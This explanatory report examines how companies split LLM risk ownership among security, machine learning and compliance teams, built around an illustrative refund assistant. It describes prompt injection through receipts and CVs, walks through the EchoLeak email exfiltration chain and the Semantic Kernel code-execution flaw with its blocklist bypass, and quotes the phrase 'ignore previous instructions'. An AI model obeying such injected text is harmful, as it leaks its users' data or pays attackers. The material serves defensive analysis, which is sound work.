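# Who Owns AI Risk: Dividing the Work Between Security, Machine Learning and Compliance Teams

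## What does it mean for a team to own an AI risk?

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies build LLMs into software that answers customers, searches documents and moves money, and that software can fail in ways that cost the company money or harm its users. The knowledge needed to prevent these failures is split among three groups of staff: the security team, the engineers who build and run the models and the software around them, and the people who handle risk and legal compliance.

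ISO Guide 73, the international vocabulary of risk management, defines a risk owner as a person or entity with the "accountability and authority to manage a risk". IADC's *Risk Owner*, an entry in a drilling-industry lexicon, repeats this definition and also attributes it to the main family of information security standards. An engineer who understands the model perfectly but cannot fund a repair or switch the system off is not a risk owner under this definition.

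### A refund assistant and its parts

Suppose a retailer runs an AI assistant that handles refunds. A customer photographs a receipt and asks for the money back. The assistant reads the photograph, looks for the purchase in the order records and, if everything matches, pays the refund with no human involved. It sends anything odd to a member of staff. Kroll, a consultancy that sells security tests, examined a real application of this design for a retail client and described it in *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026). Kroll published no amounts or refund rules, so those below are illustrative.

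The assistant has seven parts worth telling apart:

- The model takes in the photograph and some text, and returns text. It cannot pay anybody.
- The system prompt is the standing instruction that the retailer places in front of every request, for example to refund only purchases from the last 30 days and to pass anything above £200 to a person.
- Retrieved data is whatever the software fetches and adds to the model's input, here the order record and the refund policy. When the software searches a document store for this material, engineers call the pattern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Another Kroll client, an online pharmacy, used it to answer questions from drug fact sheets.
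- Tools are functions the model can call. One looks up an order and another sends money. Many systems connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside software and data. Kroll names the access checks on these connections, which developers have to build themselves, as a common source of errors.
- Accounts are the identities under which the tools run. If the refund tool's account may refund any order for any amount, then so, in effect, may anyone who manages to steer the model.
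- Servers run the code and hold the passwords and keys.
- Logs record what came in, which tools ran and what the assistant paid. Without them nobody can reconstruct a bad refund.

Together, these parts make up the LLM application, and most of the risk arises where they connect. Red Hat, a software company, describes a downloaded model as little more than a definition and arrays of numbers, which an attacker can reach only through its input. It therefore advises companies to analyse the whole system and to treat everything the model returns as untrusted until another component has validated it. If the refund model outputs the false statement "this receipt is valid", the statement does no damage until it is used. By Red Hat's account, it becomes a security vulnerability when the system uses it in a way that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, as happens when the payment tool acts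 on it.

### The three groups

The security team, usually under a chief information security officer (CISO), reads alerts, investigates incidents, scans for known weaknesses and reviews other teams' designs. It can typically change who has access to what, which network connections the company allows and what the monitoring detects. It usually cannot rewrite the refund assistant's prompt or replace its model. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, says the measures of security performance that boards care about include the number and severity of incidents and the average time to detect and respond to them. Open Security Architecture, which publishes security design patterns, adds the age of open weaknesses and sets target times for fixing them: under 7 days for critical ones, 30 for high, 90 for medium and 180 for low. These targets are hard to apply to a weakness that engineers can reduce but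 never remove.

The second group consists of the machine learning (ML) team and DevOps teams. The ML team chooses, adapts, prompts and evaluates models. DevOps teams release and run software through automated pipelines, a practice called MLOps when the software is a model. TechTarget's *MLSecOps* divides the work into design (requirements and use cases), development (data engineering and training) and operations (deployment, feedback and validation), and the people involved include data scientists, model engineers, product managers and testers. This group can change nearly everything in the refund assistant. In a normal week, it might reword a prompt, try a newer model on old receipts and make two or three releases.

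The team's measures are quality, such as the share of receipts the model reads correctly, and the speed and stability of delivery. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey lists the five figures that the DORA research programme recommends: how long a change takes to reach users, how often the team deploys, how fast it recovers from a failed deployment, what share of deployments need immediate repair, and what share are unplanned responses to an incident. DORA finds that speed and stability tend to rise together. None of the five counts weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited, so an unexploited weakness in the refund tool doesn't affect them, but fixing it takes engineering time. Google's *Embracing Risk* calls this an opportunity cost, because engineers who work on reducing risk are not building features that users can see.

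Risk and compliance staff work out which laws and contracts apply, write policies, keep the register of known risks and collect evidence for auditors. They can change the rules and decide what evidence is required before a release, but they do not change the software. They are judged on whether the company meets its duties and can prove it. That proof can take many documents. For each system, CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, requires a security and privacy plan, an assessment report, a dated list of open findings, a risk assessment, a privacy impact assessment, a contingency plan and a record of staff rehearsing that plan. Compliance staff also share the work of determining which laws apply. The UK government's *Understanding cyber security obligations* assigns this work to a project's senior owner, service owner, product manager and business analyst,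 who consult the legal and commercial teams.

These measures can conflict even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the ML team has a new prompt that reads crumpled receipts much better and wants to release it on Thursday, but security has tested only the old prompt and compliance has evidence only for that one. Software companies had a similar problem long before LLMs. In 2015, Google engineers writing for USENIX, a computing association, reported that most Google outages came from deploying changes, which set the product developers who wanted changes against the reliability engineers who answered for outages. Google introduced a shared number, an "unreliability budget", to guide the tradeoff between new features and reliability. A retailer could set a comparable figure for wrongly paid refunds, though someone would need the authority to set it. Harvey warns that giving each team its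 own metrics in isolation can lead to "friction and finger-pointing". The warning is about development, operations and release teams, but it seems likely to apply at least as strongly to groups with less in common.

### Four things that "own" can mean

When a manager says "security owns that", the sentence can mean any of the following about the refund assistant:

- Security does the work, for example by writing the check that compares a refund with the order record.
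- Security answers for the result, so that the CISO has to explain a month of fraudulent refunds to the board.
- Security has a right to be consulted before the prompt or the model changes.
- Security can stop a release.

A common tool for dividing ownership is the RACI chart, a grid that marks each person as Responsible (does the work), Accountable (answers for it), Consulted or Informed for each task. The UK government's *SbD Resources Workshop*, training material on secure design for defence projects, gives delivery teams an example chart for cyber security roles. Open Exam Prep's *Risk and Control Ownership*, a study guide for a security management exam, states the usual rule that only one party can be accountable for a given risk. RACI covers the first three meanings of ownership but has no letter for the fourth, so a release may go ahead even if a team marked "consulted" objects.

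CMS assigns all four on paper, two of them to the same officer. The business or system owner and their team assemble the evidence. A security and privacy officer, a cyber risk adviser, a privacy specialist and others review it, and it then goes through the CISO. Only the chief information officer can accept the risk, and CMS rules forbid delegating that responsibility. The same officer can also refuse authorisation, and no system may run in production without that officer's signature. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the general role in its glossary entry *authorizing official* as having the authority to "formally assume responsibility" for running a system at an acceptable level of risk.

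The CMS arrangement makes the same person accountable for an AI system and able to stop it. This helps because a CISO who can block the refund assistant but never has to answer for slow refunds has some reason to block too much, while a head of online sales who answers for revenue and can overrule everyone has reason to block too little. The drawback is a bottleneck, since a private company releasing several times a week could hardly send each prompt change to its chief information officer.

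Official guidance mostly makes someone outside the security team answerable for a risk. The UK government's *Secure by Design Principles* require risk owners to be senior people with the experience, knowledge and authority to lead on security, and leave delivery teams to meet the principles "with support from security professionals". In the exam guide, a much weaker source, the security manager likewise advises and reports but does not accept risk on the business's behalf. The risk owner for the refund assistant would therefore probably be whoever runs customer service or online retail, who may know very little about language models.

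### From a test to an accepted risk

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a system to find its weaknesses. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *CHECK penetration testing* describes testers as "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", and compares the exercise to a health check. According to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness. The test ends in a report, which the UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* guidance says should go to the technical team, the service owner and any senior managers who need to understand the risks.

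Red teaming is a looser term. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces it from Cold War military exercises, where a red team played the enemy, to cybersecurity, where it meant emulating a real attack. In AI it often means prompting a model into bad behaviour without breaking into anything. At a public event in 2023, thousands of people tried this on eight language models, with challenges that included getting a model to answer a maths problem incorrectly and to reveal a fake credit card number. A penetration tester would try to get money out of the refund assistant. An AI red team might also check whether it insults customers or rejects valid receipts in Polish. A company that hires a red team should ask which kind of work it is paying for.

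A finding is one weakness recorded in a test report. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which binds approved testers of UK public systems, requires the tester to confirm the weakness wherever possible, describe its impact in the customer's setting, rate the risk as high, medium, low or informational, and propose a solution. If the customer cannot apply the full solution in a reasonable time, the tester must offer alternatives. The standard also requires all relevant risk owners to take part in the meeting that sets the test's scope, so they should already know what the testers are looking for when the findings arrive.

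Remediation means removing the weakness, or reducing its likelihood or effect, and then testing again. At CMS, a finding stays open until the assessment team has re-examined the fix. Residual risk is the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied" (NIST, *residual risk*), and some always remains, according to the UK government's *Responding to and mitigating security risks*.

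Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by the risk owner to live with a residual risk, with reasons and an expiry date. It corresponds to "tolerate" in the UK guidance, where the other three responses are treat, terminate and transfer. The retailer could treat the refund risk by adding a check in ordinary code, terminate it by switching off automatic payment, or tolerate small losses below a set limit. It could also try to transfer the risk by contract, though the guidance notes that this shifts liability without reducing the risk. Under the guidance, teams should also record why they chose a response and keep reviewing any risk they tolerate. CMS authorisations usually last three years, or until a major change. For an LLM application, the acceptance record should probably say whether a new model version counts as a major change.

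### Security and safety

Much of the confusion about who should act comes from the words "safety" and "security". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. The paper illustrates the difference with a message sent down a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption but doesn't stop a forger, who can alter the message and recompute the checksum. To guard against forgery, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, testing the refund assistant on ten thousand ordinary receipts can show how often it errs by accident, but a fraudster will look for a rare input that makes it fail.

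Some weaknesses belong under both headings. Suppose the refund model does not reliably distinguish evidence from instructions. An honest customer submits a receipt stamped "no refunds", which was meant for a different item, and the assistant rejects a valid claim. The customer loses money even though no one attacked the system. A fraudster uses the same weakness for a prompt injection, writing an instruction on the receipt for the model to follow. The ML team would probably log the first case as an accuracy error and security would log the second as a vulnerability, in separate queues with separate deadlines, although one software change might fix both. A single failure can also involve both an attack and harm to users. When Kroll's testers got past the pharmacy assistant's filter, they made it give inaccurate drug information.

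*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026)

One recommendation is to place the analysis of attackers inside a wider assessment of harm, since a threat is one type of hazard. The opposite arrangement can overlook some harms. When the US and UK governments began to frame AI safety mainly as a security matter, experts told Axios that a narrow definition might leave out concerns such as bias (*Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, 2025). A retailer that sends every AI problem to its security team could likewise overlook customers who were wrongly refused.

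*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes security from safety by the standard applied to the system, rather than by intent. Security measures a system against a policy written by its owner, while safety measures it against the risk that society will tolerate. This distinction affects who may accept which risks. The retailer's risk owner can accept losing a certain sum to refund fraud each month, because the money is the retailer's. It is much less clear that the same person can accept, on the customers' behalf, that a certain number of valid claims will be refused.

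## Why is LLM security both an IT problem and a machine learning problem?

An instruction written on a receipt looks familiar to people who have worked on web security. For nearly 30 years, attackers have typed commands into form fields meant for names and order numbers, and web developers have a dependable way to stop them. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, warned security professionals not to apply this experience to LLMs.

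### The NCSC's argument

Software uses a language called SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose the retailer's website pastes whatever a customer types as an order number into a command that looks up the order. An attacker who types a number followed by a fragment of SQL may get every order, because the database runs the fragment as part of the command. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The programmer writes the command in advance with a gap for the order number, and the software sends the customer's text separately. The database can then only treat that text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

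An LLM has no such separation between instructions and data. The system prompt, the order record and the words on the receipt all reach the refund model as a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the application in their CV, and the model may follow it because nothing inside the model separates the recruiter's request from the candidate's text. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions, or try to detect suspicious passages. David C sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks, and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

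David C therefore prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. A customer who can't send money could trick the refund assistant into sending it. Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because no fix can rule out such tricks.

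Designers should therefore judge a system by the worst thing an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If the company can't tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions, the task may be a poor use of an LLM. David C also wants security teams and risk owners to understand that no product will remove the risk, and to be wary of claims that a product can "stop" prompt injection. He fears that LLMs will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on databases but few had dealt with the problem.

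The argument is most open to dispute where it moves from "no built-in boundary" to "no dependable boundary". Models learn many distinctions that their design doesn't enforce, and one trained on enough attacks might learn to ignore instructions on receipts almost every time. Attack success rates have in fact fallen a long way in tests. But those tests cover only the attacks that somebody tried, whereas a parameterised query also protects a database against inputs that nobody has thought of.

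### Lowering the chance and limiting the damage

The ML team tries to lower the chance that an injection succeeds. It can pick a model that resists injections better, mark the receipt text as untrusted, or add a second model, called a classifier, that looks for injections. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines hardened system prompts, a detection product, and spotlighting, a technique for isolating untrusted input. David C accepts that marking text makes attacks harder, but warns against blocking known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can reword a request in endless ways.

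Security and DevOps teams can do little about that chance. They can decide how much a successful injection achieves, and for the refund assistant they have four main ways to do it:

- Least privilege means giving each account only the access its task needs. The security team could restrict the refund tool's account to orders belonging to the logged-in customer, and to the card that paid for them.
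- Checks outside the model are ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time. In the design described earlier, the £200 limit sits in the system prompt, so an injection that overrides the prompt also overrides the limit. If the payment tool itself refuses larger sums without a staff member's approval, an injection can win at most £200 per refund.
- Sandboxing means running risky code on an isolated machine with no route to the payment system or the customer records.
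- Logging helps staff notice an attack in progress. David C suggests recording tool calls and possibly the model's full input and output. Attackers usually have to hone an injection over several attempts, and a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of one.

David C also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While reading a receipt, the refund assistant could then do no more than the customer can, so it couldn't send money. It would file a refund request, and ordinary code would check the request against the order record and pay. This comes fairly close to the protection of a parameterised query, but the assistant can no longer settle unusual cases itself. Microsoft's related approach, FIDES, uses information flow control, according to PYMNTS. Such systems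 label each piece of data by origin and block actions that depend on untrusted data.

Some defences need both IT and machine learning skills. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its browser assistant against an automated attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Claude Opus 4.5 let through 8.0% of attacks on its own and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The smaller, cheaper Haiku 4.5 went from 12.0% to 2.4%, so with safeguards it did better than Opus, the most resistant model, did without them. A company building something similar would probably need its ML team to train the detectors and its DevOps team to run them on every request.

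### Repeated attempts

An attack that fails 99% of the time sounds like a solved problem, but a fraudster can upload more than one receipt. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance that every try fails is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the fraudster has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The chance reaches 50% after 69 tries.

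Different teams control different parts of this calculation. If the ML team cuts *p* tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 300 tries drops to 26%. If the security team instead sends a customer to a human after ten uploads, the chance at the original *p* is just under 10%. With both measures, it is 1%. A fraudster with thirty accounts can still make 300 tries, so the security team also has to make accounts hard to open. Capping each refund at £200 in code limits the size of the loss. At the original *p*, 300 tries produce three successes on average, which would then cost at most £600.

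Real attacks can succeed more or less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. A single very strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and 100 attempts in 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those figures would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The formula's predictions are too high here because 4.7% is an average over cases that are not equally easy to attack. Suppose, as an extreme example, that attacks succeed on 47% of tries against a tenth of the targets and never succeed against the rest. The average for a single try is still 4.7%, but after 100 tries attacks have succeeded against only a tenth of the targets.

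The formula can also be too optimistic. An attacker who studies each refusal can improve, so a success rate measured on first attempts may understate the chance that the fiftieth succeeds. Successes are also linked across victims, since an injection that works on one retailer's assistant may well work on another that uses the same model. The 95% is therefore best treated as a warning about small percentages. To forecast its risk, a company needs to test its own application with many attempts.

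### Success rates in late 2026

Anthropic publishes prompt injection rates in the system card that accompanies each model release. The rates vary a great deal with the kind of software through which the model acts. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and later covered Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the next model.

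| Model and surface | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, same, no safeguards | up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, same, with safeguards | up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03% (2.09% with safeguards) |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
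| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Gray Swan's general test is the only like-for-like comparison between models here, and Opus 5 more than halved the rate. The later coding test used an attacker that adapts to the model, so the apparent step backwards in the results for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 may be due more to the attackers than to the models. The zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but 129 scenarios can't establish a true rate of zero. If they were a random sample of attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce a result of zero one time in twenty.

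Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation, but also identifies a type of malicious instruction that Opus 5.5 is more likely to follow than earlier models. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), this weakness concerns text that users paste in, while resistance to injections from web pages and tools has improved. In October, Anthropic released the cheaper Haiku 5.5. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a large improvement on its predecessor.

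These figures weaken the case for treating prompt injection as hopeless, though OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The figures also show why a model upgrade needs testing. If an ML team moved the refund assistant to Opus 5.5 because of the web-page results, the assistant could get worse at handling text that arrives with the customer's own message, as receipts do, even though the retailer's code hadn't changed.

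### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. It let an outsider steal a company's internal data by sending one employee an email, without the employee clicking on anything. The security research group Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June under the vulnerability identifier CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production LLM system. The exploit was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used it.

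The attack needed a chain of failures. Reddy and Gujral break the chain into six links and match each one to published lists of weaknesses and controls. They do not assign the links to teams, so the last column below is inferred from who normally runs each control.

| Link in the chain | What failed | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside email carries hidden instructions | A classifier meant to catch injections missed them | ML team for the classifier, security for mail filtering |
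| Copilot retrieves the email while answering an employee's question | Untrusted outside text sat beside confidential files | Engineers who build retrieval, under security's access rules |
| The model puts internal data into a web link | The model followed the email, and the output filter missed the link | ML team for the model, software engineers for the filter |
| The link takes the form of an image | The employee's software tries to load images automatically | Software engineers |
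| The image request goes through an approved Microsoft service | The list of approved destinations included a service that could fetch outside addresses | Security and software engineers |
| The answer does not mention the email | The employee had no sign of outside influence | ML team for the answer, security for logs |

A more reliable filter or a narrower list of allowed destinations would have broken this attack chain without any change to the model. A model that ignored the email would also have broken it. Reddy and Gujral match every link in the chain to entries in NIST's general catalogue of security controls, including least privilege, boundary protection and audit records. Most of the chain therefore involved problems that security teams already know.

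Copilot's permission system did not stop the attack because Copilot had permission to read everything involved. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' objection that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. The rule that an LLM's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text would have enforced this. But it would also have removed part of what customers pay for, since employees want an assistant that can compare a supplier's email with the internal contract. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations, and accept that this makes Copilot less useful. Someone has to decide how much usefulness to give up, and neither a security engineer nor a model engineer is the obvious choice.

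The division of work was different again for Microsoft's customers, who could not have repaired the flaw themselves. They had nothing to install, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported. Their own teams could only limit what each employee, and therefore Copilot, could read. In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed three more critical flaws that could expose data through Copilot, according to Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026), and again repaired them on its own servers.

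### The Semantic Kernel flaw

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's free framework for building AI agents, which are applications where a model chooses and calls tools. A company that builds on it has far more responsibility than a Copilot customer. In early 2026, Microsoft's researchers showed that a single prompt could make an agent built with the framework run a program the attacker chose on the agent's server (CVE-2026-26030).

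Microsoft (2026) demonstrated both problems with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model passed the word "Paris" to a search tool. The framework then inserted that word into a short piece of code, which it ran to filter the list of hotels. An attacker who could steer the model could make it pass code instead of a city name, and the framework would run it. The framework's developers had foreseen this danger and added a list of forbidden terms, but the researchers found a way around it.

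The first link, getting hostile text in front of the agent, depends on the product's designers, who decide who can reach the agent and what it reads. The ML team can influence the second link by making the model less likely to pass on a strange value. Microsoft's framework developers are responsible for the third, since they wrote the code that ran the value. The DevOps team of the company using the framework chose the version and the storage component, and only one storage component, in its default setup, was vulnerable. The last link is the server, where DevOps and security decide what a hostile program could reach.

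The official advisories make the flaw sound much less like an AI problem. Microsoft (2026) says an attacker needs network access to an application that accepts filter text from users, and its description of the attack doesn't mention a language model. Microsoft classed the flaw as an exposed dangerous function, rated it 9.9 out of 10 for severity and recorded no exploitation. The remedy was also conventional. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), which carries the advisory of 19 February, tells users to upgrade to version 1.39.4 or, failing that, to avoid the vulnerable component in production.

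Microsoft's repair relies mainly on a list of what the filter may contain, such as comparisons and simple arithmetic, and rejects nearly everything else. Engineers can write such a list because filters use a small formal language with few legitimate uses, but nobody can write one for receipts or emails, which may legitimately contain almost any sentence. Lists of forbidden terms are weak in both settings, but only the Semantic Kernel team could replace them with something much stronger.

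After upgrading, a company still didn't know whether someone had already used the flaw. Microsoft advises defenders to work out when they ran a vulnerable version and search that period for signs of an attack, such as unexpected programs started by the agent. If they find any, they should replace the passwords and keys the agent could reach. The security team would run the search, but DevOps knows the dates, and the ML team may be the only group that can tell a normal tool call from a strange one.

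The same researchers found a second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, in another edition of the framework. A developer had accidentally labelled a file-transfer function as a tool that the model could call, so an attacker could use the model to move a file from the sandbox to the host machine. Microsoft removed the label and added a check on where files may go. Somebody in each company therefore has to know which functions the model can call, because a one-line edit can change that list and no model evaluation would detect it.

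### What penetration testers find

Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, publishes counts of the weaknesses its testers find in LLM applications. In its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), SQL injection was the largest category for 2024, with 19.4% of findings. Insecure output handling, where an application passes the model's output to other software without checking it, made up 14.5%, and prompt injection made up 11.5%. Stored cross-site scripting, an old web flaw that lets an attacker plant code that runs in other visitors' browsers, made up 9.7%.

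The two old web flaws together make up 29% of the findings, and adding insecure output handling brings the total to nearly 44%. An ordinary software team could in principle fix all of these without changing the model.

Two years later, the results are different. Using the company's 2026 data, Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports that prompt injection accounts for 37.6% of findings. Insecure output handling accounts for 10.2%, disclosure of sensitive information for 6.2%, and excessive agency, where the model can do more than its task requires, for 4%.

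The two sets of figures don't show that prompt injection has tripled or that older flaws have become less common. The 2026 article gives no share for SQL injection, which could account for any part of the 41.5% of findings outside the categories it lists. Prompt injection's share could also have risen because testers looked harder for it. Customers who once ordered a test of a website with a chatbot may now order a test of the chatbot itself, and testers have had two more years to practise.

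The samples may also be small. Cobalt bases its 2025 report on more than 16,000 tests of all kinds but does not say how many involved LLMs. It would take at least 165 findings to produce all seven percentages in its 2024 chart, and 19 of those 165 would be prompt injections. The true total could be much larger, but if it is near 165, a handful of unusual clients could have changed the ranking. All of the figures also come from companies that chose to pay Cobalt, which has an interest in presenting AI as risky. The figures are decent evidence that both kinds of weakness turn up regularly, but weak evidence of a trend.

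Cobalt considers AI risk "additive, not substitutive", meaning that a web application with an LLM can still suffer SQL injection and can now also suffer prompt injection. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on a trend.

Two cases in Cobalt's 2025 report show that prompt injection findings can need work from different teams. In one, testers got an AI tutor to discuss topics unsuitable for its students' age. The recommendations included a better system prompt and stronger filters on input and output. In the other, testers got a financial company's fraud detector to reveal personal data and the layout of its database. The fix was mainly to restrict the model's access to the data fields it needed. Routing every prompt injection finding to the ML team would therefore be roughly right for the tutor but wrong for the fraud detector.

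### Ordinary application security or a new discipline?

Microsoft's researchers lean towards the first view. They conclude that neither Semantic Kernel flaw was a bug in the model, which worked as intended when it turned a request into a tool call. "Your LLM is not a security boundary", they write, and developers should be as suspicious of any value the model can influence as web developers already are of text from strangers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's entry for EchoLeak, also supports this view. It classifies the flaw as command injection, a category much older than LLMs.

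A supporter of this view could add that companies have always employed confusable deputies. A refund clerk can be fooled by a convincing lie, and no training entirely prevents it. Retailers therefore limit how much a clerk can pay out alone and check the till at night. The refund assistant needs similar limits and checks.

The analogy with the clerk fails on scale and repair. A fraudster who finds the right words can use them on the assistant thousands of times in an evening, and on every other company that runs the same model, whereas a clerk would probably notice after a few attempts. When a developer replaces a vulnerable database command with a parameterised query, a tester can confirm that the flaw has gone, but after an ML team rewrites a prompt, the tester can only report that the attack works less often, and the next model version may change that rate again. Teams therefore need to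 measure attack success rates after every change, a kind of testing that ML engineers do routinely but few security teams have had to learn. The command injection label on EchoLeak also encourages the comparison that David C considers dangerous, because it suggests that a lasting fix exists.

Neither the IT view nor the machine learning view covers all the evidence. The flaw in Semantic Kernel was an ordinary one with an ordinary fix, but attackers could reach it in a new way, through the model. EchoLeak combined ordinary flaws with one that nobody knows how to remove. A company that can start with only one kind of work should probably start with containment, because a limit such as a payment cap also holds against attacks that nobody foresaw.

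Containment helps much less when the harm comes from what the model says, as when Kroll's testers pushed the online pharmacy's assistant into giving inaccurate drug information. The security team can limit which records such an assistant reads, but there is no payment to cap, and a patient may act on the answer before anyone looks at the logs. Safety in such applications depends mostly on how well the ML team can make the model and its filters work, and on whether a pharmacist checks the answers.

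## Which teams own AI risk in companies today?

Survey firms usually ask which executive or team looks after AI across a whole company, and seldom ask who owns the risk of a single system like the refund assistant. The share of respondents who name the security chief or the security team ranges from 7% to 53%, depending on the question and who answers it.

### Accountability by company size

AI governance is the rules, approvals and oversight that a company applies to its use of AI. The most detailed figures on who is accountable for it come from IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, an executive search firm. Their October 2026 report on how companies organise security draws on more than 1,400 CISOs and security staff, but IANS asked only the CISOs about AI, and 514 answered. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) gives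 the results by revenue. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) adds a figure for heads of AI security at mid-sized companies. In the table, CIO stands for chief information officer, the executive who runs a company's IT.

| Company revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO accountable for AI governance | CIO accountable for AI governance | Dedicated head of AI security | Head of AI security with another job too |
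|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | 6% | 38% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | 9% | – |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | 18% | 47% |

At the largest companies, the most common answer was a chief AI officer or head of AI, at 22%. In each size band, between 15% and 19% of CISOs said no single executive was accountable, though Coker puts the low end at 14%. That leaves about a third of companies in each band where someone else is accountable, perhaps a chief risk officer or the head of legal.

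The fall in the CISO's share is too large to put down to chance. If the respondents were a random sample, the true figure behind the 26% could plausibly be between 21% and 32%. The 7% represents only five people out of 73, but its plausible range still stops at about 15%. The chief AI officer's lead over the CIO at the largest companies is much less certain, because it is based on about 16 people against 13. A repeat of the survey could easily reverse it.

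The most likely reason for the fall is that small companies have fewer executives to choose from. In a company of a few hundred people, the CISO may be the only senior manager whose job is already to write rules about technology and check that people follow them. A large bank has a risk department and can afford a chief AI officer. This might also explain why the CIO's share peaks in the middle band, where companies tend to have a substantial IT department but may not yet have hired anyone specifically for AI.

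The largest companies are about one and a half times as likely as the smallest to have a head of AI security, and three times as likely to have someone who does nothing else. Including people who combine the role with another leadership job, 65% of the largest companies have one, compared with 44% of the smallest by Hinton's figures. Counting only dedicated posts, the shares are 18% and 6%. The 9% figure for mid-sized companies very probably counts only dedicated posts too, since it falls between those two. Press accounts can make the gap look much larger by mixing the two measures. Coker, for example, compares the 65% with the 6%, which suggests a tenfold gap.

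Nick Kakolowski, a research director at IANS, told Hinton that respondents mentioned this new role more often than any other. Steve Martano, a partner at Artico, told Coker that companies now pay a premium for leaders who can bridge technical security, risk and compliance. Artico recruits such leaders, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but the claim fits how knowledge is split among the three groups.

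Together, the two sets of figures suggest that large companies usually separate AI security from AI governance. Nearly two-thirds of the biggest have a head of AI security, but hardly any of their CISOs are accountable for AI governance. Their boards are not yet doing much of the governing either. Among companies with $10 billion or more in revenue, 21% have a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI fully in place, compared with 9% of the rest, and between 43% and 48% have no plans for one.

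In February, IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) described CISOs as emerging leaders of AI governance across their organisations. In IANS's own October survey figures, fewer than one in five CISOs held primary accountability. Both can be true, since a CISO may draft the AI policy and run the meetings while a CIO is accountable for the result. But IANS sells security advice and presumably wrote the February article for CISOs, so the October numbers deserve more weight.

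### Who secures AI

Other surveys covered security rather than governance, and their results differ from each other more than the IANS figures vary with company size.

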